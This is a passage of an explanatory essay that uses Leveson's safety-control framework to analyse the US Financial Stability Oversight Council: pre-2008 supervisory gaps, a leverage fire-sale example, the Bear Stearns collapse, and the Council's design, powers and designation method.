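# The Financial Stability Oversight Council as a controller of system-wide risk, and its lessons for AI

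## What a controller is, and who watched the whole financial system before 2008

The Financial Stability Oversight Council is a committee of United States financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. Congress created it in 2010, after the worst financial crisis in more than 75 years, to look for threats to the financial system as a whole. The country already had many financial regulators, but the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) reports complaints, including from some of the regulators themselves, that gaps and silos had hampered regulators while the crisis was building.

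Whether the Council filled the gap depends on what the job was. Safety engineers would call it the job of a controller, a person or body responsible for keeping a process within safe limits by observing it and acting on it. They developed the idea through work on aircraft, chemical plants and spacecraft. It applies fairly well to finance, and people now raise the same question about companies that develop artificial intelligence.

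### Accidents as failures of control

Safety engineers traditionally explained an accident as a chain of failures. A part breaks or an operator makes a mistake, which causes another failure, and so on until the accident happens. Engineers therefore tried to prevent accidents by making parts more reliable, adding backups, and putting barriers between one failure and the next.

Nancy Leveson, an aerospace engineer at MIT, came to think the picture no longer fitted the systems people were building. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) set out a replacement called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, an accident happens because nothing adequately enforced a limit on how the system could behave. At the Bhopal chemical plant in India, water had to be kept away from a particular chemical, and NASA's Mars Polar Lander had to hit the ground with no more than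 a certain force. Broken parts can breach limits like these, but so can bad designs, bad decisions, and sound parts that interact in ways their makers never considered.

Enforcing a limit takes a controller, and Leveson lists four conditions for control. The controller needs a goal, such as keeping the pressure in a reactor below a fixed level. It needs control actions, which are ways to change the process, such as opening a valve, cutting the heat or issuing an order. It needs a process model, which represents the state of the process and how it will respond. And it needs feedback, which is information from the process that keeps the model accurate.

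Meeting three of the conditions is not enough. The Mars Polar Lander's software had a goal and could command the descent engines, but it mistook sensor noise for touchdown and shut the engines down while the craft was still falling. The captain of the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the mooring believing that the car deck doors were shut when they were open. Both actions fitted the controller's process model, but the model was wrong. Delay can cause similar failures. Commands take time to carry out, the process takes time to respond, and sensors report only at intervals, so a controller may be correcting a state that has already passed.

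Controllers usually sit in a hierarchy. Leveson's general diagram runs from the legislature, through government agencies and company management, down to the people and machines that operate the physical process. Each level sends orders or rules to the level below and receives reports back. Leveson calls this hierarchy the safety control structure. An investigator who follows Leveson asks why the structure failed to enforce the limit, instead of stopping at the last person who operated the controls.

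Leveson looks at the whole structure because she treats safety as an emergent property, which arises from how the parts fit together and has no meaning for one part alone. An engineer can test a valve on a bench to measure its reliability, meaning how often it meets its specification, but cannot call it safe without knowing what plant it sits in and what the other valves are doing. In Leveson's example, a gun is as reliable in a crowded mall as in an empty desert, but it is less safe in the mall. An emergent risk is likewise a danger that comes from the interaction of parts and that nobody can see by inspecting each part alone.

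Fifteen years later, Leveson wrote in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that such losses, in which every component works as its designers intended, were growing in number and importance. Unusually, she measures risk by how well the controls can enforce the limits, rather than by how likely something is to break. By that measure, a system can still be very dangerous even if all its parts are sound.

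Leveson's 2011 book uses air traffic as an example. If every aircraft flies the best route for itself, they may all arrive at a popular hub at the same time, and traffic suffers throughout the system. Air traffic control exists to manage this problem, which no pilot can manage alone. A few lines later, in a single sentence, Leveson says the same engineering ideas could benefit social systems and gives the financial meltdown that began in 2007 as an example.

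### Ten firms that all obey the same rule

In a simple example, ten investment firms each hold $100 million of the same asset, bought with $95 million of borrowed money and $5 million of their own. The $5 million is the firm's equity, which absorbs losses. Leverage is assets divided by equity, so every firm starts at 100/5 = 20. A regulator caps leverage at 20, and all ten firms comply.

Now the price of the asset falls by 1%. Each firm's holding is worth 99 and its debt is still 95, which leaves 4 of equity and leverage of 99/4 = 24.75, above the limit of 20. A firm with 4 of equity may hold at most 20 × 4 = 80, so it sells 19 and uses the money to pay its debt down to 76. Its leverage is back at 20, and an examiner would find no violation.

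However, selling lowers the price, say by 1% for every 100 sold. If only one firm had to sell, its 19 would lower the price by 0.19% and leave it with leverage of about 20.8, a small breach that a small further sale could fix. But all ten firms suffered the same fall, so all ten sell. Together they sell 190, which takes another 1.9% off the 80 that each of them has left.

| | One firm sells alone | All ten sell |
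|---|---|---|
| Sales per seller | 19 | 19 |
| Total sold | 19 | 190 |
| Further fall in price | 0.19% | 1.9% |
| Assets left per seller | 79.85 | 78.48 |
| Debt per seller | 76 | 76 |
| Equity per seller | 3.85 | 2.48 |
| Leverage | 20.8 | 31.6 |

Each firm followed the rule, but together their sales pushed all ten further over the cap than the original shock had. To get back to leverage of 20, each firm must now sell about 29 more of its assets, and this second round takes equity to about 1 and leverage to about 46. On the same assumptions, a first price fall of 1% sets off selling that dies away only when each firm is down to about 7 of assets and the price has dropped by more than 9%.

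The arithmetic assumes that each firm gets the full price for the 19 it sells. Losses on those sales would make the outcome worse. If the firms sold, on average, halfway down the 1.9% slide, equity would end the first round near 2.3 and leverage near 34. The figure for price impact is only an illustration, and a deeper market would absorb the 190 with a smaller fall in price.

The supervisor of one of these firms would have seen a breach and then a textbook correction. The outcome depends on the ten firms' combined sales of 190, which appear on no single firm's balance sheet. To calculate that total, someone has to know that the other nine firms hold the same asset under the same cap, and to act on it, that person needs power over all ten. For instance, requiring each firm to hold 6 of equity in good times would be enough, because a 1% fall would then leave leverage at 99/5 = 19.8 and no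 firm would have to sell.

Microprudential supervision aims to keep each firm sound, while macroprudential supervision aims to keep the whole financial system stable. A cap that examiners check firm by firm is microprudential. Systemic risk is the risk that distress spreads through the financial system badly enough to damage the wider economy. It is an emergent risk in Leveson's sense, and a microprudential supervisor can do excellent work and still miss it.

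Trouble can spread through loans as well as prices. *Engineering Financial Safety* (Spencer, 2012), a master's thesis that Leveson supervised at MIT, describes a chain of loans under a rule that every bank must be able to repay half of what it owes within a day. Bank A keeps half of its deposits and lends the other half to Bank B, which keeps half of that and lends the rest to Bank C. All three comply with the rule. If C then fails to repay B, B may be unable to repay A.

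How much this kind of forced selling contributed to the 2008 crisis remains open to argument. The most useful official review is *Financial Markets Regulation* (2009), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Some of the studies it covered suggested that sales by indebted firms could drive prices down in a spiral, in the extreme to "fire sale" levels below what the assets were fundamentally worth. Some of the regulators and market participants GAO interviewed had generally not seen sales set off spirals, while others said that sales of various debt instruments had done so. Another explanation was that prices had been too high and were returning to normal levels. GAO thought it unlikely that any single theory would explain everything. The example of the ten firms shows only that the danger can exist when every firm is in compliance.

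### Who supervised what in 2007

American financial supervision developed over about 150 years, largely in response to successive crises. According to GAO's *Financial Regulation* (2009), almost a dozen federal agencies shared the work with hundreds of state agencies and numerous self-regulatory organizations, which are industry-funded bodies that make and enforce rules for their members under government supervision.

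Several agencies supervised banks, and did so more closely than other financial firms were supervised. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency oversaw nearly 1,700 banks with national charters. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, oversaw nearly 900 state-chartered banks that belonged to its system, as well as the holding companies that owned banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits, was the main federal supervisor of more than 5,200 other state-chartered institutions. Savings institutions, or thrifts, had their own agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision. Both banks and bank holding companies had to meet minimum capital ratios.

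The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which Congress founded to police the securities markets, oversaw the five big investment banks (Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley). From 2004 it supervised their parent companies through a voluntary program, which the firms considered necessary to keep operating in Europe. The SEC could remove a firm from the program, but GAO found that it had no authority to make a firm fix a problem. It also could not lend in an emergency, as the Federal Reserve could to commercial banks. At the end of 2007 these firms held between $26 and $34 of assets for every dollar of equity, against an average of about $13 at the five largest banking groups. At 30 to 1, a fall of just over 3% in the value of the assets wipes out the equity. The comparison between the two groups is rough, because the ratio treats all assets as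 equally risky and leaves out whatever a firm keeps off its balance sheet. The SEC's chairman said that "voluntary regulation does not work" when he suspended the program in September 2008.

The government rescued the insurer American International Group (AIG) that same month. State regulators oversaw its insurance companies, as they did the rest of the industry. The Office of Thrift Supervision oversaw the parent company because it owned a thrift. GAO noted that thrift holding companies had no fixed capital ratio to meet; the office judged each one's capital according to its risks. AIG's heaviest losses came from credit default swaps, contracts that work like insurance against a borrower's default. Many of the markets in such privately traded contracts had no regulator.

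States were the main regulators of mortgage brokers and lenders outside the banking groups, while the Federal Trade Commission enforced federal consumer protection law. Hedge funds typically had no capital requirement, and regulators relied on the banks and brokers that lent to the funds to be cautious.

A single bad mortgage could pass through most of these jurisdictions, with each supervisor seeing only one stage. A state-licensed broker arranged the mortgage, a nonbank lender funded it, an investment bank packaged it with others into a security, AIG insured part of that security, and a bank might hold the rest in an entity off its balance sheet.

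Nobody was responsible for overseeing the connections between the stages, because Congress had assigned each agency a type of firm or a type of product. When Congress let banks, securities firms and insurers combine in 1999, it kept this division, so each supervisor oversaw its own product within the merged company. GAO illustrated the result with a chart of a hypothetical financial group. Six federal agencies each oversee part of the group, along with state and foreign regulators and self-regulatory organizations, and two of its subsidiaries have no regulator.

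GAO lists the stability of the financial system among the four broad goals of American financial regulation, and the Federal Reserve could provide emergency loans. But the statutes typically did not tie an agency's specific duties to the broad goals, and an emergency loan is a control action for use once trouble has started. On August 22, 2008, the Federal Reserve's chairman, Ben Bernanke, was still raising the issue of authority for macroprudential oversight, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Macroprudential Oversight*. Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on September 15, and the damage quickly spread to another sector. Savers treat money market funds much like bank accounts, and 25 managers of these funds had to step in to protect their investors from losses on Lehman's debt.

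### Bear Stearns as an engineering accident

Melissa Spencer's thesis examines the March 2008 collapse of Bear Stearns as an accident. She used CAST, a method Leveson built on STAMP for working out why controls failed, with the firm's balance sheet in place of the physical machine. In her analysis, the accident was the firm telling the SEC on March 13 that it would be unable to operate normally the next day. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent Bear Stearns $12.9 billion, and over the following weekend JPMorgan agreed to buy it for $2 a share, a price the two firms later raised to $10.

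Spencer's timeline includes a good example of a wrong process model. On January 30, Bear's treasurer reported that, because of an accounting error, the firm had $5 billion less in ready funds than it had thought. The SEC demanded daily reports from then on. On March 3 it inspected the firm's reserve of ready funds and found "no significant issues." Ten days later Bear could not go on without help. The SEC had plenty of feedback by then, but only about one firm's reserves, and Bear collapsed because many other firms stopped dealing with it.

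That dependence on others is Spencer's most original point. Bear's traders could change the balance sheet only by finding someone willing to trade or lend. The firm also relied mainly on these counterparties to gauge its own health. In engineering terms, the market was both the sensor and the actuator (the device that carries out a control action). When counterparties suspected trouble, they pulled back, so the firm lost the ability to change its balance sheet just as it learned that it needed to.

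She writes that the regulators' responsibilities included monitoring how the parts of the financial system connect, but that they mistakenly assumed the failure of a single institution would not affect the entire system. She also lists, as one cause of the accident, too much attention to nominally healthy balance sheets at the expense of the safety of the overall market.

A top-down analysis has to start from the highest controller, and Spencer could not identify one. The SEC, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury divided oversight among them, and it was unclear who regulated many of Bear's subsidiaries. She took the "inability to define a single 'top'" as a sign that the system was flawed and needed a single macro regulatory body. Her first recommendation is to have such a body for the whole financial sector, and her second is that it invest in understanding the system's complexity.

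The thesis cannot show whether any particular agency had a legal duty to watch the connections. Spencer had no inside knowledge of how the agencies worked, so she assigned the duty to the federal regulators as a single unit. She acknowledges this, as well as her reliance on media accounts of Bear. She also says her conclusions are not especially new, since her purpose was to try out the method on a social system.

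Spencer also raises an objection to the method, taken from the political scientist Laurent Dobuzinskis. He argued that in engineering a controller stands outside the thing it controls, as a thermostat stands apart from the air it measures, whereas much of what people call regulation happens inside a system as its members adjust to one another. Spencer answers that STAMP has room for controls that are part of the system's own components. That is a fair reply, but the objection keeps some force because banks, unlike air, can look for weaknesses in the controls on them. Spencer herself observes that they were constantly looking for regulatory loopholes and finding them.

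### What the official investigators named

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official inquiry that Congress set up in 2009, approached Bear Stearns differently. It attributed the firm's failure to risky mortgage assets, reliance on short-term funding, high leverage, weak governance and inadequate supervision by the SEC. The conclusion, which Spencer reprints in full, concerns only one firm and one regulator, apart from a remark that the government thought Bear too interconnected to fail.

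GAO's auditors came closer to identifying the gap. They reported in January 2009 that no regulator had the task of assessing risks across the entire financial system. GAO's July 2009 audit, which Congress had ordered in the previous autumn's bailout law, was more specific, and its findings fit the case of the ten firms almost exactly. Each regulator was primarily responsible for individual markets or institutions. GAO found that none had clear responsibility for assessing the possible effects of leverage building up across the system, or of institutions all trying to reduce their leverage together.

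GAO does not describe this in terms of controllers, and its finding concerns only clear responsibility for making an assessment, which is narrower than the common claim that nobody was watching. An agency could look beyond its own firms without having that duty. GAO said that regulators without a responsible body might be limited in their ability to prevent or soften the next crisis, but it did not claim that such a body would have prevented the last one. Still, the goal comes first among Leveson's four conditions because an agency with no duty to assess collective selling has little reason to collect figures on who holds what, work out how the sales would add up, or ask Congress for powers over firms it does not oversee.

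GAO advised Congress, which was already moving toward a systemic risk regulator, to consider having the regulator measure and monitor leverage across the system. The regulator would also evaluate options for limiting leverage's tendency to rise in good times and fall in bad ones. In Leveson's terms, these tasks amount to a goal, feedback and the beginnings of a process model. The recommendation did not specify what control actions the regulator should have.

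## The design of the Council, 2009 to 2010

GAO's advice left open who should watch the whole financial system and what that body should be able to do about the dangers it found. Congress could make one agency responsible, either the Federal Reserve or a new one, or form a council of the existing regulators' heads. It chose a council and split the job in an unusual way. The Council can decide which companies need stricter supervision, but other agencies must supervise them.

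### One regulator or a committee of regulators

The debate began with the Treasury Department's June 2009 white paper, *Financial Regulatory Reform*, which favored a larger role for the Federal Reserve. It proposed a Financial Services Oversight Council to identify emerging risks and help the agencies cooperate. But according to the law firm Jones Day's summary, *Financial Regulatory Reform* (2009), the Federal Reserve would identify, supervise and regulate any company whose size, leverage and connections could threaten financial stability if it failed. The council would gather information and refer risks to regulators with the authority to respond. It would have eight members and a permanent staff at the Treasury, according to a Treasury press release.

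The draft bill that followed in July, the Treasury Department's *Financial Services Oversight Council Act of 2009* (2009), made the council almost purely advisory. The council could recommend companies for stricter supervision, but the Federal Reserve would decide. The Federal Reserve had to consult the council before writing the main rules for those companies, but did not have to follow its advice. The draft set no voting rules. The council's only binding power was to collect information. Its chairman could require reports from any American financial firm, but only to assess whether an activity or market threatened stability.

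Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner (2009) defended this arrangement before the Senate Banking Committee. He said that supervising the largest and most connected firms was a specialized task that needed an institution with the capacity to do it and clear accountability for the result. The Federal Reserve already supervised bank holding companies. He also argued that a council would be too slow in an emergency: "You don't convene a committee to put out a fire." In November 2009 he told Congress that the biggest firms needed "single-point accountability" and should not be regulated by a council.

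AIG was a good example for Geithner. In testimony from January 2010 (House Oversight Committee, 2012), he listed regulators in 20 states, more than 130 foreign governments and the Office of Thrift Supervision among those overseeing parts of the company. None of them was adequately aware of what was happening there. The Federal Reserve, which had no role in supervising AIG, had to provide the emergency money. If so many supervisors could each oversee part of AIG and miss the danger, a committee of supervisors might miss it too. In Leveson's terms, Geithner wanted one institution to have the goal, the process model and the control actions.

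A new agency could have met the same need. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation (2022), a research group on financial policy, has published a plan on its website for only two or three federal regulators: the Federal Reserve, a new United States Financial Services Authority, and possibly a separate agency to protect consumers and investors. This would remove many of the boundaries between regulators, leaving fewer gaps to watch. But Congress would have had to merge or abolish agencies while they were still dealing with a crisis.

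The case for a council starts with the fact that existing regulators already held the information and legal powers. If some of the ten firms in the earlier example answer to the SEC and others to a banking agency, a council can bring both regulators together without transferring staff or powers. The Congressional Research Service notes that, after the crisis, it was commonly argued that regulators must work together to contain systemic risk, and adds that a diversity of views among them could reduce groupthink. A council vote can also check a powerful agency. Under the Treasury's plan, the Federal Reserve would have chosen the companies, written their rules and enforced them, and nobody else could have stopped it from expanding its own authority.

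The Washington Times (2009) reported that some members of Congress were already pushing for a council of regulators when Geithner dismissed the idea in June 2009. The two sides were partly arguing about different jobs. Geithner was persuasive about daily supervision and emergency response, where a committee is slow and can blur responsibility. The council's supporters had the better case on spotting dangers that span several agencies' jurisdictions. Neither argument settles who should act after a danger is spotted but before it becomes an emergency, when a macroprudential controller is most useful.

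The bill took just over a year to get from the white paper to the President's signature. The Congressional Research Service's *The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act* (2010) describes its passage. The House passed its own bill on December 11, 2009, merging several that its committees had written issue by issue. Senator Christopher Dodd's bill appeared on March 15, 2010, and the Senate passed its version by 59 votes to 39 after finishing debate on May 20. Members of both chambers then negotiated a common text. The House approved it on June 30 by 237 to 192 and the Senate on July 15 by 60 to 39, and President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act on July 21, 2010.

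By then the proposed council had become the Financial Stability Oversight Council, with much more authority than Geithner's Treasury had proposed. The biggest change was that the Council, instead of the Federal Reserve, would decide which nonbanks to put under Federal Reserve supervision. A nonbank here is a financial company that is neither a bank nor a bank holding company, such as an insurer, a lender or an asset manager. Congress also added members, gave the Council a research office with its own staff, and required regulators to respond to the Council's formal recommendations. Geithner became the Council's first chairman.

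### Purposes, members and votes

The U.S. Code gives the Council three purposes. The first is to identify risks to American financial stability, whether they come from the distress or activities of large, interconnected financial companies or from outside finance. The second is to promote market discipline by ending any expectation that the government will protect a company's shareholders, creditors and trading partners from losses. The third is to respond to emerging threats. The Council also has 14 more specific duties, including monitoring the financial marketplace and identifying gaps in regulation.

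The statute supplies the goal that GAO could not find in 2009, but this goal is much vaguer than a pressure limit on a reactor. The statute does not define an acceptable level of systemic risk or a way to measure it, so the members have to judge when the risk is too high.

The Council has ten voting members. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and eight others head federal regulators: the Federal Reserve; the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency; the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation; the SEC; the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures and many other derivatives; the National Credit Union Administration; the Federal Housing Finance Agency; and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which the Dodd-Frank Act created. The tenth is an independent insurance expert whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms for a six-year term. Insurance needed a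 special seat because the states regulate it and there was no federal insurance regulator to send a voting member.

Five more members advise the Council but do not vote. They are the directors of the Office of Financial Research and the Federal Insurance Office, both in the Treasury, and three state regulators, one each for insurance, banking and securities. The state officials serve two-year terms. The member agencies can vote to let the chair exclude the nonvoting members when the others need to discuss confidential supervisory information.

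Under the U.S. Code, the Council by default decides by a simple majority of the voting members then serving, which is six votes when all ten seats are filled. The most important decisions need two-thirds, or seven of the ten, and a vote to designate a company must also include the Treasury Secretary. The Secretary can therefore block a designation even if the other nine members agree that the company threatens the financial system.

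The Congressional Research Service notes that several member agencies have boards or commissions, some of them bipartisan by law, that make decisions by majority vote. On the Council, only the head of each agency votes, and may do so without the other members' consent. A chairman can therefore support a recommendation that the rest of the commission would reject, and the commission would then have to decide whether to follow it.

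The Treasury Secretary chairs the Council and is arguably best placed to lead it, because the regulators are supposed to be equals. The danger is that the Secretary's job is to carry out the President's economic program, while Congress designed many of the regulators to have some independence from the President. The chair calls the meetings, which must take place at least once a quarter, and in practice sets the agenda. A majority of members can also call a meeting, so the Secretary cannot prevent the Council from meeting.

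To stop members from hiding behind a consensus, Congress required every voting member to sign a statement to it with each annual report. The member either declares that the government, the Council and the private sector are taking all reasonable steps to ensure financial stability, or explains what more they should do. The chair must also testify about the report each year before a committee of each chamber. In a safety control structure, the statements and testimony are reports to the level above the Council, which is Congress.

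### The Office of Financial Research

The Treasury's 2009 draft would have given the council some Treasury staff. The Act went much further by creating the Office of Financial Research to collect and standardize data for the Council, study risk, and build tools to measure it. The original provisions for the Office, in the U.S. Code (2011), are the most ambitious part of the Council's design as a controller.

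The Office can require reports from any financial company, including banks and insurers, to assess whether the company, an activity or a market threatens financial stability. Its director can subpoena the data, and a court can punish a company that disobeys. The Act also requires the Office to collect "position data" on the assets and liabilities on a company's balance sheet. These data must identify the company's counterparties and be detailed enough for someone else to value each position. A supervisor of the ten firms would have needed data like these.

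The Office has a research center to turn the data into a process model. Its duties include developing measures of risk to financial stability, monitoring changes in system-wide risk, assessing stress tests (exercises that estimate a company's losses in a hypothetical crisis), and investigating market disruptions. The Office's director reports to Congress each year, and no other official can require advance approval of the testimony, so Congress can hear an account of the system's condition that the Treasury has not edited.

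The law also slows the feedback. Before demanding a report from a company that another agency regulates, the Office must coordinate with that agency and use existing information whenever possible. Member agencies have three years to put the Office's data standards into effect before the Office can do so itself. The Council may request any data it needs from a member agency, but this provision only authorizes the agency to hand them over and does not require it to. Congress may have assumed that agencies whose heads sat on the Council would cooperate.

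The Office is part of the Treasury, which limits its independence. The President appoints its director, with the Senate's consent, for a six-year term, and the director may not lead a financial regulator at the same time. The director has sole discretion over how to carry out the Office's duties, but must consult the Treasury Secretary on its budget and staff. Congress did not protect the director from removal without cause, as it did some regulators.

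Neither the Council nor the Office depends on annual appropriations from Congress. The Federal Reserve paid the Office's expenses for the first two years. After that, the Treasury was to charge fees to designated nonbanks and to bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets, a threshold Congress raised to $250 billion in 2018. The Treasury Secretary sets the fee schedule with the Council's approval, and the fees must equal the Office's total expenses, which include the Council's. The Congressional Research Service observes that such funding is unusual for bodies that are not regulators. The funding does not protect the Council and the Office from a Secretary who wants them smaller, because the Secretary sets the Council's budget and has a say in the Office's.

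### The powers one by one

The Council's powers are spread over several titles of the Act. In the table, "simple majority" means that the section sets no special voting rule, so the default applies. The last column shows where each power fits in the control loop that Leveson describes.

| Power and section | What it allows | Vote needed | Does it bind anyone? | Place in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
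| Information (112, 153, 154) | Requesting data from agencies; requiring reports from companies through the Office of Financial Research | Simple majority, or the Office's director after consulting the Council | Companies must report; agencies have permission to share | Feedback |
| Monitoring and annual report (112) | Identifying threats and gaps, and reporting them to Congress | Simple majority | No | Process model |
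| Designation (113) | Placing a nonbank under Federal Reserve supervision | Two-thirds, including the chair | Yes, the company | Control action: selects who is supervised |
| Financial market utilities (Title VIII) | Designating payment, clearing and settlement systems for stricter risk standards | Two-thirds, including the chair | Yes, the utility | Control action: selects who is supervised |
| Jurisdiction disputes (119) | Proposing which agency should oversee a company, activity or product | Two-thirds | No | Advice on who should control |
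| Recommendations (120) | Urging regulators to tighten rules on an activity | Simple majority | No, but a regulator must comply or explain within 90 days | Advice on a control action |
| Grave-threat measures (121) | Approving Federal Reserve limits on a large bank group or designated nonbank | Two-thirds | Yes, the company | Control action, through the Federal Reserve |
| Emergency leverage limit (165(j)) | Finding a grave threat that requires a cap on a company's debt | Simple majority | Yes, the Federal Reserve and the company | Control action, through the Federal Reserve |
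| Consumer-bureau rules (1023) | Setting aside a rule that endangers banks or financial stability | Two-thirds; the chair alone can delay the rule | Yes, the bureau | Control action: removes a rule |

Designation was the Council's main new power. A company qualifies if its distress, or the nature, size, connections or mix of its activities, could threaten financial stability. The Council must consider ten listed factors, including leverage, short-term borrowing and links to other large financial companies, along with anything else it considers relevant. If the available information is not enough to decide, the Council can ask the Federal Reserve to examine the company solely to help it decide whether to designate. The company may challenge a designation in federal court within 30 days, and the court may consider only whether the decision was arbitrary and capricious. The Council designated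 four companies, and by the end of 2018 none remained designated.

Financial market utilities are the systems through which financial companies pay one another and complete their trades. A clearinghouse, for instance, stands between buyers and sellers so that each deals with it instead of the other. Designation subjects a utility to the Act's risk rules (Financial Stability Oversight Council, 2011). The Federal Reserve, the SEC or the CFTC then writes the standards, depending on the type of utility.

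Title VIII also gives the Council its strongest power over a regulator, the only one in the table that lets it order a regulator to make a rule. If the Federal Reserve thinks the SEC's or CFTC's standards for a clearing system are too weak, it must explain why in writing. The other agency has 60 days to object or to describe what it will do. Under the U.S. Code, the Council then decides by a two-thirds vote whether the answer is good enough or the agency must write new standards.

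Recommendations under Section 120 reach far more of the financial system. The Council can urge a regulator to limit or ban a risky practice, or to require more capital from companies engaged in it. It must first consult the regulator, ask for public comment and consider the cost to long-term economic growth. The regulator then has 90 days to impose the recommended standards, impose similar ones that the Council accepts, or explain its refusal in writing. The Council reports the outcome to Congress, which may embarrass a regulator that refuses, but there is no other penalty. If the companies involved have no regulator, the Council can only recommend new legislation.

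Under the Act, if two agencies disagree over who oversees a company or product, either can ask the Council for help. The Council's answer needs two-thirds of the votes, more than a Section 120 recommendation does, and still doesn't bind either agency.

The Act gives the Federal Reserve and the Council two shared powers for emergencies. Under Section 121, as set out in the U.S. Code, the Federal Reserve must first decide that a large bank holding company or a designated nonbank poses a grave threat. If two-thirds of the Council approve, the Federal Reserve must then restrict the company's mergers, products or activities and, as a last resort, make it sell assets. The two-thirds need not include the Treasury Secretary. The Council would have to designate any other nonbank before the Federal Reserve could use the power against it.

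Under Section 165(j), if the Council finds that a company poses a grave threat to financial stability, the Federal Reserve must hold the company's debt to no more than 15 times its equity. That equals assets of 16 times equity, well below the 26 to 34 times that the big investment banks had at the end of 2007. But because the limit applies only after the finding, it could add to the instability it is meant to reduce. Suppose a company has assets of 100 and equity of 4. To meet the limit by selling assets, it would have to sell 36 and shrink to 64, probably while prices were already falling. Raising new equity would avoid the sales, but investors may not offer it to a company that the government has just called a grave threat. The U.S. Code requires the Federal Reserve to set timelines for compliance, and a generous timeline would reduce the danger, but a lower cap in good times would be safer.

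The Council's most direct power is over the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. It can cancel the bureau's rules, such as one on mortgage lending, but cannot make the bureau write stricter ones. According to the U.S. Code, a member agency has ten days after the bureau publishes a rule to petition against it, and must first have tried in good faith to settle the matter with the bureau. The chair can suspend the rule for up to 90 days while the Council considers the petition. If two-thirds of the members then find that the rule would put the soundness of the banking system or the stability of the financial system at risk, the rule becomes unenforceable.

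### Choosing the companies without writing the rules

After the Council designates a company, the Federal Reserve takes over almost immediately. Under the U.S. Code, the company has 180 days to register with the Federal Reserve, which must then set enhanced prudential standards. These are the stricter rules on capital, liquidity and risk management that also apply to large bank holding companies. They limit how much one company can be exposed to another and require plans for winding the company up if it fails. The Council may recommend what the standards should contain, but the Federal Reserve can decide differently.

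The Federal Reserve also checks whether designated companies comply. Under the U.S. Code, it can require sworn reports from them, examine them and enforce the standards. The Council "is not a regulator," according to the Congressional Research Service. It can obtain information through the Office of Financial Research, but it has no examiners and cannot fine a company for breaking a rule.

In the same law, Congress gave the Federal Reserve a stronger power than it gave the Council. Some subsidiaries of a designated company have their own regulators. If the Federal Reserve finds that such a subsidiary is breaking the rules or threatening financial stability, it can recommend that the subsidiary's regulator act. If that regulator takes no acceptable action within 60 days, the Federal Reserve can take the action itself. Section 120 gives the Council no such backup power, so a regulator's rejection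 of its recommendation is final unless Congress changes the law.

Suppose the ten firms that all followed the same leverage cap are nonbanks, and the Office of Financial Research collects their position data. Its researchers could see that all ten hold the same asset and calculate that a 1% fall in its price would set off combined sales of $190 million. That is a large improvement on 2007, at least in law. But the Council cannot order the remedy, which was for each firm to hold $6 million of equity in good times instead of $5 million.

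The Council could try designating the firms, which would let the Federal Reserve raise their equity requirements. But it would have to designate them one at a time, finding in each case that the company could threaten the financial stability of the United States. The danger comes from all ten firms acting together, and each contributes only a tenth of the sales. The Council may weigh a company's connections and activities as well as its size, so it has some room to argue that a firm is dangerous because of what the others hold, but the legal test still applies to each company separately.

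A Section 120 recommendation fits the problem better because it concerns an activity, and the Council could adopt one with six votes. The firms' regulator would then have 90 days to raise the equity requirement or explain why not. If the ten firms had three different regulators, the Council would need all three to agree. If one raised the requirement and the other two declined, the firms under those two would keep holding $5 million each, and a 1% fall in the price would still force them to sell.

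## Four companies designated and released, 2012 to 2018

Designation was the Council's strongest power over individual companies outside banking. Between July 2013 and December 2014, the Council designated the insurers AIG, Prudential Financial and MetLife and the lender GE Capital. By late 2018, none of the four was still designated. GE Capital had sold more than half of its assets, MetLife had won in court, and the Council had voted to release AIG and Prudential for reasons that outsiders still find hard to check.

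### How the Council planned to choose

Congress had listed ten factors for the Council to weigh but set no figure for any of them. The Council spent 18 months and three rounds of public comment working out a method. It published the method in April 2012 as a procedural rule with guidance attached, *Authority To Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies*.

In the guidance, the Council defined two phrases from the Act. A company is in "material financial distress" when it is in imminent danger of insolvency or default. It threatens financial stability if its troubles would disrupt lending or markets severely enough to significantly damage the broader economy. The Council would assume that the distress came when the whole industry was already under stress and the economy was weak, because one company's failure may do more harm then.

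The Council expected a company's distress to spread in three main ways. The first is exposure, where the company's lenders, investors and trading partners lose so much that they get into trouble themselves, as Bank B did when Bank C could not repay it. The second is asset liquidation, where the company sells its holdings quickly and pushes down prices for everyone who owns the same assets, which is how the ten firms with the same leverage cap hurt one another. The third is the loss of a critical service that markets rely on and that no other company can readily supply.

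The Council also sorted the ten factors into six categories. Size, interconnectedness and substitutability (how easily others could replace the company's services) would help it assess the damage a company's distress might do. Leverage, existing regulation, and the risk of running short of cash would help it assess how vulnerable the company was to distress. MetLife later won its lawsuit partly because of the distinction between damage and vulnerability.

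Companies would go through three stages. Stage 1 was a numerical filter that used only information the Council or its member agencies already had. To reach Stage 2, a company had to have at least $50 billion in assets and meet at least one of five other thresholds.

| Stage 1 measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Total consolidated assets (required) | $50 billion |
| Credit default swaps that others have written on the company | $30 billion, gross |
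| Derivative liabilities | $3.5 billion |
| Total debt | $20 billion |
| Leverage (assets to equity) | 15 to 1 |
| Debt due within 12 months, as a share of assets | 10% |

The asset threshold matched the one that then subjected bank holding companies to enhanced prudential standards. The Council chose several of the other thresholds by looking back at the crisis, and Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers would both have met those for debt, leverage and short-term debt. The Council estimated that fewer than 50 companies would pass the filter, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Final Rule on Designation of Systemically Important Companies* (2012). It could also consider a company that did not meet the thresholds.

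In Stage 2, the Council studied each remaining company, using mostly public and regulatory information, and began consulting the company's regulators. A company did not learn that it was under formal consideration until Stage 3, when the Office of Financial Research asked it for internal material such as funding details and counterparty positions. If the Council then proposed to designate it, the company could ask for a hearing before the final vote.

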